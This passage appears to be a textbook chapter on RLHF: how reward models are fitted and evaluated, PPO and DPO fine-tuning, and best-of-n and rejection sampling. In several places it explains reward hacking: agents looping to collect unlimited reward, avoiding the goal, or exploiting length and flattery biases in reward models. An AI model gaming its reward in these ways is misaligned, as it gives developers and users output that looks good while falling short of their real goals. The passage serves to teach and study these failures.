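A written judgement can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. *R-Align* (2026) compares two ways of grading generative reward models on HelpSteer3, the dataset of Wang and colleagues. Accuracy on the labels had a correlation of only 0.37 with the quality of the agents trained using the reward models. A grade that also measured whether the reasoning was sound had a correlation of 0.95. Part of this gap may arise because all the models had similar accuracy, between 73% and 76%, and a narrow range tends to weaken a correlation. Still, developers who use generative reward models should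 read some of the judgements as well as count the correct verdicts.

### Comparing trajectories

When the agent is a game player or a robot, raters usually compare short clips of its behavior, but the reward model has to score each step. The method that Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017 adds up the step scores within each clip and puts these totals, called partial returns, into the Bradley-Terry formula. It therefore assumes that people prefer the clip in which the agent collected more reward.

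*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where the assumption that people prefer the clip with the higher partial return seems wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, a car swerves to avoid a crash and scrapes the wall. The first clip has the higher partial return because only the scrape has been penalized so far, but most people would surely prefer the second.

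Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, meaning how much the agent's decisions fell short of the best available ones. Where actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \big(\text{reward collected} + V(\text{end})\big)$$

where $V$ is the most that a perfect agent could still earn from that point on. Suppose every step costs 1 point and the goal is five steps away, so $V(\text{start}) = -5$. In one clip the agent takes two steps towards the goal, and its regret is $-5-(-2-3)=0$. In the other it takes two steps away, and its regret is $-5-(-2-7)=4$. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual method predicts an even split. The regret model puts the negative of regret in place of the score and predicts that 98% of raters will choose the clip that approaches the goal.

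The researchers taught people a delivery game to see which description fits real raters. The game gave 50 points for reaching the destination, deducted 50 for hitting a sheep and usually deducted 1 or 2 per move. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, including anyone who preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for partial return, where guessing gives 0.69. This means the regret model typically gave people's actual choices a probability of about 57%, against 54% for partial return. Neither model predicts a single choice well, but the difference mattered for training. With small sets of roughly 20 to 90 comparisons, the regret model more often produced a near-optimal driver. With about 180 or more, both models always did. Partial return managed this only after the researchers had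 collected extra comparisons specifically to help it. Before that, it had produced drivers worse than random.

#### How the wrong assumption misleads an agent

Adding a constant to the reward at each step can change which behavior is best when the agent can decide how long an episode lasts. Suppose the true reward is −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal. A reward model fitted to partial returns could equally well learn +1 per step, because adding 2 to every step's reward leaves the difference in return between clips of equal length unchanged. An agent trained on that model would avoid the goal forever to keep collecting reward, instead of reaching it as quickly as possible. Fitting to regret doesn't have this problem, because changing which actions are best also changes the regret of the clips.

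*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when raters judge by regret but the developer assumes they judge by partial return. The model then learns how much worse each action is than the best one available, and the developer mistakes this for a reward. The mistake would be harmless if the model learned these values perfectly. The best action in every situation would score 0 and all others would score less, so an agent that maximised its total score would act correctly.

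Learned scores contain errors, however. If some loop of actions adds up to slightly more than zero, the agent can collect unlimited reward by repeating it and never finishing. If every loop adds up to less than zero, the agent will head for an ending even in a task that it should continue. The researchers compared agents that maximised the total with agents that simply took the highest-scoring action at each step. Performance differed in only 75 of 1,080 runs on small grid tasks, and in 73 of those the loop totals correctly predicted which agent would do better. The wrong assumption is therefore often harmless, which may explain why the 2017 method has worked so well, but it can give an agent an arbitrary bias towards finishing or carrying on. Extending the training clips past the end of each episode with steps worth 0 reduces the problem but does not remove it.

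#### Changing the question instead

A developer can also try to get raters to judge the way the method assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about outcomes moved people slightly but significantly towards partial return, while the one about decision-making made no significant difference, perhaps because people already leaned towards regret. These groups had only nine people each.

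Training the raters had a stronger effect. Groups of ten who learned to calculate partial return or regret followed the method they were taught. In an unfamiliar game, those taught partial return still followed it, but training in regret no longer made a measurable difference. The researchers suspect that the regret method was too tiring.

Regret isn't always the right assumption either. It requires raters to recognise good decisions, which is hard in a field they don't know. It also assumes that they separate good decisions from good luck, which they may not do. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' lottery example, a rater can sensibly prefer winning to losing and still think that buying the ticket was a mistake. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise that partly accounts for what a clip is likely to lead to, without making all of the regret model's assumptions.

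Comparing whole episodes avoids much of the difficulty. If two episodes start in the same place and run to their end, and actions have predictable results, partial return and regret give identical predictions. But the rater then gives only one label for all the actions in both episodes, and the reward model must infer which actions the rater liked. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses whole-episode comparisons despite this harder learning problem because the labels better match how people judge.

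The distinction mostly disappears for a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, but it returns when raters judge part of a chain of reasoning, because they imagine how the reasoning will continue. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) introduces a regret-based training method that needs no separate reward model. With a correction for answer length, an AI judge preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to a fixed opponent's 37% of the time, compared with 24% for direct preference optimisation (DPO), the usual method of this type, and 35% for KTO, another existing method. KTO beat the regret method on another benchmark with a larger model. The results show that the method trains well, but because the preference data was synthetic, they provide little evidence about whether human raters think in terms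 of regret.

### Tests to run before using the scores

The basic test of a reward model is how often it gives the higher score to the answer the rater chose, measured on comparisons that the developer kept out of training. The developer should set aside whole prompts. If a rater ranks nine answers to one prompt and the developer splits the 36 resulting pairs between training and test, the model will already have been trained on answers in the test. Noise in the labels also limits accuracy, since even a perfect model won't match the raters' mistakes.

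A reward model may rank responses well but still be poorly calibrated. A well-calibrated model that predicts 90% for a group of pairs should be right on about 90% of them. If it is right on only 150 of 200 such pairs, or 75%, the gaps between its scores are too wide. Here, halving every score would lower the prediction from 90% to 75% without changing any ranking.

The next test uses outputs unlike those in the training data, such as answers from a newer agent, on another subject, or to prompts with typing errors. *Reward Auditor* (2025) measures how much a reward model's judgement worsens when its inputs change in realistic ways. Agents trained with the most seriously flawed reward models tended to do worst under similar changes (rank correlation −0.88).

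#### Length and style

A reward model can also reach high accuracy through a shortcut, such as favoring longer answers. Suppose raters preferred the longer answer in 65% of comparisons. A model that scored answers only by length would then be 65% accurate. A more typical model might be right 90% of the time when the preferred answer is longer, but only 50% of the time, no better than chance, when it is shorter. Its overall accuracy would still be 76% ($0.65 \times 0.9 + 0.35 \times 0.5$).

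Splitting the test pairs by length shows whether the reward model tends to score longer answers higher. The same method works for bullet points, confident wording or flattery. But longer answers often contain more useful material, so a link between length and score doesn't prove bias. A more direct test is to change an answer's style while keeping its content, for example by padding it with repetition or turning its paragraphs into a list, and check whether the score rises. The public benchmark RM-Bench does something similar. According to *Reason Only When Needed*, it tests whether reward models detect subtle differences in content and resist differences in style.

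*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) explains why a small bias matters. It treats the score as a mixture of real quality and an irrelevant feature that happened to earn votes. The score predicts quality well as long as the two occur together, but an agent trained to score highly can produce outputs with plenty of the feature and little quality. The paper constructs a simple case in which the reward looks accurate in training and RLHF still makes acceptable answers rarer.

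### What benchmark scores predict

Public benchmarks let developers compare reward models without collecting new labels. RewardBench, from 2024, uses pairs of answers, and leading models came to score very highly on it. RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, uses 1,865 mostly new prompts, usually with one good answer and three bad ones, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original. The table compares the best score-only model in the 2025 results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model used as a judge.

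| What the test checks | Skywork-Reward-V2 (score only) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties between equally good answers | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The ties test checks a reward model's calibration on questions with several correct answers. An agent asked to name a colour of the rainbow may say red or green, for example, and the reward model shouldn't strongly favour either, because training might then teach the agent to always give that answer. To do well, the reward model must score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between the two groups must be larger than the spread among the correct answers.

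A reward model with a good benchmark score is likely to do well at picking the best of several answers. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers per prompt, and the quality of the chosen answers correlated with the benchmark score at 0.87. This is not surprising, since the benchmark itself consists of picking the best answer.

Benchmark scores predict much less about the results of training. The same researchers used 17 reward models to train one agent with PPO, the most common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. Very weak reward models gave poor results. But reward models with benchmark scores from about 50 to 68 all raised the agent's average score on its tasks from 54 to around 60, if they were a good match for the agent. When the reward model and the agent came from different starting models, results dropped sharply, and some of the reward models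 with the highest benchmark scores hardly improved the agent.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports a negative correlation, across the language models it tested, between reward model accuracy on RewardBench 2 and how much the trained agent improved. The researchers used another reward model as their measure of true quality, which is a weakness, but they saw similar trends when an AI judge compared the agents' answers. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether scores follow individual users' preferences, claims a much closer link than other benchmarks to results from both best-of-n selection and PPO.

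Accuracy is a weak guide for two reasons. First, it measures which answer scored higher but not by how much, and Malik and colleagues cite research showing that the spread of scores across an agent's own answers also affects training. A reward model that gives nearly the same score to everything the agent writes may rank those answers correctly and still give it very little to learn from. Second, benchmarks also include answers from many other models, and mistakes on answers the agent would never produce don't affect its training.

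A developer can therefore use a public benchmark to rule out weak reward models, but should choose among the rest by testing them on the agent's own outputs and running short training trials. Malik and colleagues advise against simply downloading the top-ranked model. They recommend using the method behind it with the developer's own starting model and prompts.

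## Fine-tuning an agent on preference data

If a developer trained an agent only to maximize its score from a reward model, the agent would learn to always give the same top-scoring answer to a given prompt, even if another answer scored almost as well and was actually better. Developers therefore penalize the agent for moving away from the starting model, which they have usually already trained to imitate good examples.

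### The objective and its solution

For a given prompt, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ the probability that the agent in training gives it, and $r(y)$ the reward model's score. The developer looks for the agent that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

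The first term is the agent's average score. The KL divergence measures how far the agent's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and is zero if they haven't changed. The number $\beta$ sets how many points of reward are subtracted for each unit of divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) says this penalty keeps the agent close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and preserves variety in the agent's answers.

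This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Multiplying each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and dividing by the total $Z$ gives new probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with starting probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta=1$, the products are 0.5, 0.82 and 1.48, which total 2.79. Dividing by 2.79 gives 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53.

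| | Answer A (reward 0) | Answer B (reward 1) | Answer C (reward 2) | Average reward | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| $\beta=1$ | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| $\beta=0.5$ | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.92 |

An agent that always gave answer C, the best answer, would earn an average reward of 2, but its KL divergence would be $\log 5\approx1.61$. With $\beta=1$, that leaves 0.39 after the penalty, so by this measure the agent would be worse than the untrained model, which scores 0.70. The solution in the table scores 1.03.

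Comparisons don't determine how the scores for one prompt relate to those for another, but the solution doesn't depend on this. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every score for a prompt leaves the resulting agent unchanged, because that amount cancels when we divide by $Z$.

The multiplier is always positive, so any answer that was possible at the start remains possible. With $\beta=1$, if one answer scores 10 points below another, its probability relative to the other falls by a factor of about 22,000. It can still appear, which matters if a single appearance could do serious harm. An answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero however high its reward, and even a valuable behaviour is hard to find in real training if the agent almost never tries it.

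### The reinforcement learning loop

The total $Z$ runs over every text the agent could write, so nobody can compute it for a real chatbot. Reinforcement learning approaches the solution by trial and error instead. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT. With some invented numbers, one round goes like this:

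1. The system picks a prompt. Nobody needs to have compared answers to it, and OpenAI used about 31,000 such prompts.
2. The agent writes an answer.
3. The reward model scores the answer, say at 2.0.
4. The system subtracts the penalty $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$. If the agent is now four times as likely as the starting model to write this answer and $\beta=0.2$, the penalty is $0.2\times\log 4\approx0.28$, which leaves 1.72. In practice, the system charges it piece by piece as the text unfolds.
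5. Another network, the value model, has estimated how well the agent would do. If the estimate was 1.2, the answer beat it by 0.52, so the training algorithm makes the answer more likely. An answer that falls short of the estimate becomes less likely.
6. The next round starts with the updated agent.

Averaged over many answers, the penalty in step 4 is $\beta$ times the KL divergence. OpenAI's algorithm, PPO, also limits how much one update can change the agent. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) notes that later research on language models found that this limit rarely takes effect, because the finished agent stays close to its starting point. Some developers therefore use REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm. Another alternative, GRPO, drops the value model and compares each answer's score with the average score of several answers to the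 same prompt.

The KL penalty doesn't preserve everything the starting model could do. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3, the model it came from, on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. OpenAI greatly reduced these losses by mixing in more training on the kind of text GPT-3 originally learned from, and raters liked the answers just as much.

### Training on the comparisons directly

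Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same solution without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\beta\log Z$$

This still contains $Z$, but $Z$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores. When we subtract one answer's reward from the other's, $Z$ disappears. For a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the predicted probability of the rater's choice is

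$$\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$$

This holds in the three-answer example. With $\beta=1$, the probability of answer C rose from 0.20 to 0.53, a log ratio of 0.97, and that of answer A fell from 0.50 to 0.18, a log ratio of −1.03. The log ratios differ by 2, which is the gap between the two answers' rewards.

The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Developers use the same loss to fit a reward model, but in DPO the scores come from the agent's own probabilities. In both cases, the updates are largest where the current prediction is most wrong. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting from DPO, the model could degenerate.

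A small $\beta$ allows large changes. With $\beta=0.1$, the difference between the two log ratios has to reach 10 before the model predicts a 73% chance of the rater's choice, which means the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one must rise about 22,000-fold. If the chosen answer is 200 words long, making each word about 5% more likely is enough.

One weakness of DPO is that its loss can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two log ratios. Suppose the chosen answer's probability drops from 0.20 to 0.10 and the rejected answer's from 0.50 to 0.05. The loss improves because the odds have moved fivefold in favour of the chosen answer. But the probability of some other answer has risen from 0.30 to 0.85, and the comparison contained no information about those other answers.

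Raheja and Pochhi (2026) call this likelihood displacement in their survey of these methods, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. They also point out that DPO enforces the KL penalty only at the final solution, not during training. If every recorded comparison of two answers favours the same one, the loss keeps improving as the gap between their log-probabilities grows, without limit. A variant called IPO instead targets a gap of fixed size.

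| | Reinforcement learning | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Networks needed | Agent, frozen starting model, reward model and usually a value model | Agent and frozen starting model |
| Answers used in training | New ones from the agent throughout | Those in the dataset |
| Prompts without comparisons | Useful, because the reward model can score the answers | Not useful |
| Limit on movement | A penalty on each answer the agent produces | Part of the loss, but fully effective only at the solution |

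In the original experiments, with language models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and was at least as good at summarising and single-turn dialogue. DPO is also much easier to run, and both advantages help to explain its popularity. But Raheja and Pochhi cite studies in which PPO did better when the preference data lacked variety.

### The experiments that established the method

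Learning a video game can take thousands of hours of play, so it wasn't clear in 2017 that people could supply enough comparisons to train a capable agent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues ran three processes at the same time. The agent practised using the current reward model, a person compared pairs of clips from that practice, and the reward model learned from the person's answers. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and the hired raters typically took three to five seconds per comparison.

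On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than a standard agent trained on the real score, because people rewarded it for getting closer to other cars, while the standard agent had trouble passing any. Each human result came from a single run, so small differences between tasks mean little.

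The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function, by making 900 comparisons themselves in under an hour. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons of Atari clips would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, not much more than the $25 of computing time for training. Human feedback had become cheap enough that reducing its cost further would hardly matter, at least for tasks a person can judge in seconds.

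Five years later, InstructGPT applied the method to general requests. Raters preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

The 85% figure doesn't isolate the effect of the comparisons, because InstructGPT had also learned from about 13,000 prompts with human-written example answers. Its win rate of about 73% against a model fine-tuned only on those examples is a better measure of that effect. Most of the evidence comes from raters hired in the same way as those who supplied the training data, but a separate group who had supplied none favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. The gains were uneven. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared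 with 41% for GPT-3, but two tests of social bias showed no significant improvement.

An agent's behavior depends heavily on which comparisons it is trained on. Anthropic researchers trained one set of agents on helpfulness comparisons alone and another on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. *Constitutional AI* (2022) reports that the agents trained on both were significantly more harmless. The training method was the same, so the difference came from the added harmlessness comparisons.

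The paper on that project, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), reports better results on almost all standard language tests after training, whereas OpenAI had seen some declines. It also reports that reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence, so each extra point of reward required a larger increase in divergence than the last. Similarly, in the three-answer example, halving $\beta$ nearly tripled the KL divergence, from 0.32 to 0.92, but increased the gain in average reward only from 0.65 to 1.06. Reward here means the reward model's score, so the pattern doesn't show that people liked the later answers better.

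### Fresh and fixed comparisons

Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training to test what happens when they no longer reflect the agent's current behavior. A program compared the clips by their true reward, which ruled out human error. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies. The reward model was trained only on the early agent's clumsy play and captured only part of the goal.

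That agent kept producing new behaviour, which shows that training can include new behaviour without new judgements of it. Standard reinforcement learning generates new behaviour, but if the developer never updates the reward model, that behaviour is scored using old judgements. DPO on a fixed dataset includes neither new behaviour nor new judgements.

Raheja and Pochhi present a theoretical result that DPO is guaranteed to reach the best agent only if its dataset covers everything the agent might produce. Reinforcement learning needs coverage only of what the best agent would produce, because it can try new answers and see how they score. It has this advantage only if the reward model scores the new answers correctly, which the reward model in Pong did not do.

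Developers have mostly responded by collecting comparisons in rounds. Bai and colleagues updated the reward model and the agent about once a week with new human feedback. Meta used five rounds of reward modelling for Llama 2, according to Jelley and colleagues. InstructGPT was closer to using a fixed set of comparisons, since most of them came from models trained only to imitate examples and only some came from agents already trained by reinforcement learning.

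DPO can also work in rounds if the current agent writes new answers and raters or an AI judge compare them. For developers who have to use an existing public dataset, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training the model to imitate the dataset's preferred answers, which reduces the mismatch between the starting model and the source of the data.

### Agents that play and move

Recent work on games and robots uses the same method as chatbots, but mostly without human raters. Jelley and colleagues wanted an agent that always chose one particular launch pad in Bleeding Edge, a console game in which players run from a starting point to one of three pads. An agent trained to imitate 9,875 hours of human play reached one of the three pads 56% of the time. Further training on 300 good runs, split equally between the pads, raised this to 89%.

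A program then compared the agent's runs. It ranked reaching the desired pad above reaching another, reaching any pad above reaching none, and faster runs above slower ones. After training on about 100 of these comparisons, a reward model could predict the rest with over 90% accuracy, provided it was built on the agent's own network. A person could have made that many comparisons in under an hour, though probably with more mistakes.

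Reinforcement learning with these reward models worked well for the left pad, but the success rate for the right pad was only about 40% after a day of training. The goals looked equally hard, so the researchers examined the agent's earlier runs. Half of all episodes began from the starting points on the right, but these accounted for only 1% of the runs that had reached the right pad. The agent almost never reached the right pad from there, so reinforcement learning had almost no successful runs to reinforce. Training on the 300 good runs had made the agent more reliable but had also narrowed its behaviour.

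The researchers solved this by having the agent imitate the top-scoring 20% of its earlier runs before starting reinforcement learning. It then learned to reach either pad almost every time. The researchers found a KL penalty unnecessary, probably because they retrained only the last part of the network, which limited how much the agent's behavior could change.

In *Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) try to give a particular style to an agent that already plays well. Their method, ALIGN-GAP, trains a reward model to score just ten episodes of the desired style above the agent's own play. Retraining the agent directly with that reward model often ruined it. In one task with a simulated running robot, the agents that set the target style earned 105 points on the standard reward, while the retrained agent scored 105 points lower than they did, losing practically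 all its skill.

ALIGN-GAP prevents this in two ways. It gives credit only for improvement, by subtracting the score that the original agent's actions would have received in the same situations. It also changes the goal gradually:

$$R=(1-\alpha)\,r_{\text{game}}+\alpha\,R_{\text{style}}$$

where $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1 during training. A quarter of the way through, the game's own reward still has three times the weight of the style reward. With these changes, the running robot finished less than one point from its target.

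ALIGN-GAP beat the other fine-tuning methods on 17 of 21 tasks, but this is weak evidence about human preferences. In the 12 robotics tasks, the "human" data came from agents that the researchers had trained on altered rewards. The nine Atari tasks used sorted episodes from a Google dataset of games played by learning agents, not people. The main measure was how closely the final scores matched, and the researchers acknowledge that two agents can earn the same score in different styles. The experiments do show that a reward model can recognise a style from very little data, and that suddenly switching to a new reward can destroy existing skills.

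Verma, Kulur and colleagues (2026), in *PREFINE*, adapt DPO to make trained control agents safer. For each task they use 100 safe, successful runs and 20 unsafe ones. Two runs rarely pass through the same situation, so there are no ready-made pairs of actions to compare. PREFINE creates them by pairing the recorded action in each situation with the one the current agent would take. It labels the recorded action as better if the run was safe and worse if the run was unsafe. Some of these labels are bound to be wrong, since a safe run can include a risky move.

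PREFINE adds a term to the DPO loss that directly raises the probability of the actions in the safe runs. In a test without this term, the agent became safer but its performance collapsed early in training. The extra term makes it harder for the loss to improve while good actions become less likely.

The full method brought the average safety cost below the allowed limit on 11 of 12 tasks. Reward also fell on 11 of the 12 tasks, and its average dropped from 0.87 to 0.65, so the results don't support Verma and colleagues' claim that the method maintains the original performance. On one task, in which a ball has to move as fast as it safely can, reward fell from 0.95 to 0.41. Some loss may be unavoidable where speed is the danger, and the method still usually kept more reward than the alternatives that met the safety limit. No rater took part here either, because runs were classed as safe or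 unsafe using a numerical cost threshold.

### The preference stage in current training

InstructGPT's training began with imitating examples, then fitted a reward model, and then applied reinforcement learning. Reports on open models from 2025 describe how developers now combine the preference stage with training on automatically checked rewards.

DeepSeek's report on its R1 model describes four training steps. The model first imitated several thousand worked solutions. It was then trained with reinforcement learning on problems in areas like mathematics and code, where simple rules could check the answers. Next it imitated about 800,000 selected examples. Only the last step, another round of reinforcement learning, used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, along with more checkable problems. The helpfulness model judged only the final answer, not the reasoning before it, so that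 preferences about presentation would interfere less with how the model solved problems.

Alibaba's report on Qwen3 describes a similar order. The last stage covers more than 20 kinds of task and scores responses with rules where possible, reference answers for some other tasks, and a reward model trained on human preference data where there is no reference answer. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research group, put the preference stage (DPO) between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mostly checkable tasks.

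The Olmo 3 pairs also show that an entire stage called preference training can use no human preference judgments. For the reasoning model, a strong language model generated the preferred answers and a much weaker one generated the rejected answers, on the assumption that the stronger model's answers would be better.

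## Filtering outputs and training examples with a reward model

The simplest way to filter an agent's outputs with a reward model is best-of-n, which works like this each time someone sends a request:

1. The agent writes n answers, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. The reward model scores each one.
3. The system sends the user the highest-scoring answer and discards the rest.

Best-of-n always releases an answer, even when all n are bad. A system with a score threshold instead withholds any answer that the reward model scores below a fixed number. The system must then refuse, try again or pass the request to a person.

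Rejection sampling runs best-of-n in advance on a large set of prompts and fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring answers, so that the model needs to generate only one answer to each user prompt. Some papers also call best-of-n itself rejection sampling.

### WebGPT, Sparrow and Llama 2

OpenAI's WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that searched the web to answer questions from a Reddit forum. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained it to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations and fitted a reward model to about 16,000 human comparisons of answers. When WebGPT generated 64 answers to a question, people preferred the one the reward model scored highest to a single unfiltered answer 68% of the time. After reinforcement learning with the same reward model, they preferred the new model's answers to the original's 58% of the time. Combining the two methods was hardly better than filtering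 alone.

Best-of-64 had the advantage of far more computing time per question, and it could visit many more websites and judge the results with hindsight. Nakano and colleagues add that the reward model had learned mostly from answers by imitation-trained and best-of-n agents, so it may have been easier for reinforcement learning to exploit.

Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from 2022, wrote eight answers and sent the user the one with the best combined score from two reward models. It wrote four answers without searching the web and four that each used a different search result. One reward model predicted which answer raters would prefer, and the other estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken each of a list of rules, such as a ban on financial advice. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), Glaese, McAleese and colleagues asked raters whether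 answers that cited evidence were plausible and supported by that evidence.

| Sparrow version | Without choosing among eight | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 70% | 71% |
| Fine-tuned to imitate good answers | 57% | 76% |
| Reinforcement learning | 68% (best of two) | 78% |

The margins of error are two to four percentage points, so the two best results are about equal on this measure. But reinforcement learning with best-of-eight did best overall when Glaese and colleagues also counted raters' preferences and broken rules. In WebGPT, the combination added little. The difference may be because Sparrow's eight candidates always included answers with and without evidence, which kept them varied even after training.

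Meta relied on rejection sampling for the early preference-trained versions of its Llama 2 chatbot. In each round, the largest model wrote several answers to every prompt, and Meta fine-tuned it on the answer that the best available reward model scored highest. Meta also fine-tuned the smaller models on these answers. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the third version learned only from the second version's answers and became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier rounds and says this helped considerably, but gives no figures.

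Rejection sampling remains common. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 answers per prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical range of 4 to 64 and says that developers train many production models this way. Developers of reasoning models often use rejection sampling after reinforcement learning. *LLM Post-Training* (2025) describes how they filter the trained model's answers for correctness and clarity, then combine the remaining answers with other data to make a new training set, often of around 800,000 examples. Much of that filtering checks whether an answer is correct, so human preferences play a smaller part than they did in Llama 2.

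### How far best-of-n moves the output distribution

With best-of-n, users receive a different mix of answers than the agent writes. To measure the difference, rank all possible answers by score and let $u$ be the share of the agent's probability that lies below a given answer. For a single random answer, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

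$$\log n+(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

because $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ for the best of n.

| n | Upper bound on KL divergence | Highest possible win rate against a single answer, by the reward model's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% |

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The derivation assumes that each possible answer is very unlikely, which is reasonable for long texts but not for short ones. If an agent says "yes" or "no" with equal probability and "yes" scores higher, best-of-n can at most make it always say "yes", so the divergence never exceeds $\log 2\approx0.69$, however large n is.

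The bound grows slowly, so a large divergence requires many answers per prompt. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses the formula to plan an experiment and needs 405 answers per prompt to reach a divergence of 5.

Best-of-n achieves a high average reward for the KL divergence it causes. In the earlier example, three answers have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. Best-of-4 returns the best answer whenever it appears at least once among the four samples, which happens 59% of the time. The average reward is 1.53 and the KL divergence is 0.56, while the highest average reward possible at that divergence is only slightly higher, at 1.55. Beirami and colleagues also cite experiments in which best-of-n gave a better trade-off between win rate and divergence than reinforcement learning did.

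A filter can only choose among answers the agent already writes, so best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as before. If the agent writes a particular harmful answer once in a million attempts, best-of-64 will return it at most 64 times in a million.

The win rates in the table can be derived by comparing the best of n answers with one new answer. Each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new one wins once in n + 1 comparisons on average. Ties can only lower the selected answer's share of wins. For WebGPT's best-of-64, the reward model would score the selected answer higher up to 98% of the time, but people preferred it only 68% of the time. Disagreement between raters explains part of this gap, and the reward model's errors probably explain much of the rest.

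*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that no method that only samples answers and scores them can achieve a higher win rate than best-of-n. Best-of-n can still select answers that score well only because of the reward model's errors, and this is more likely when n is large. The paper proposes a variant to prevent this.

### Cost compared with fine-tuning

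Best-of-64 requires 64 answers and 64 scores for every request. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing time once, but adds none to each answer afterwards. Suppose the training uses as much computing time as writing 15 million answers. Best-of-16 writes 15 extra answers per request, so it would use that much extra computing time after one million requests, even without counting the scoring. A popular chatbot would pass that point within hours, but a company with few users may never reach it.

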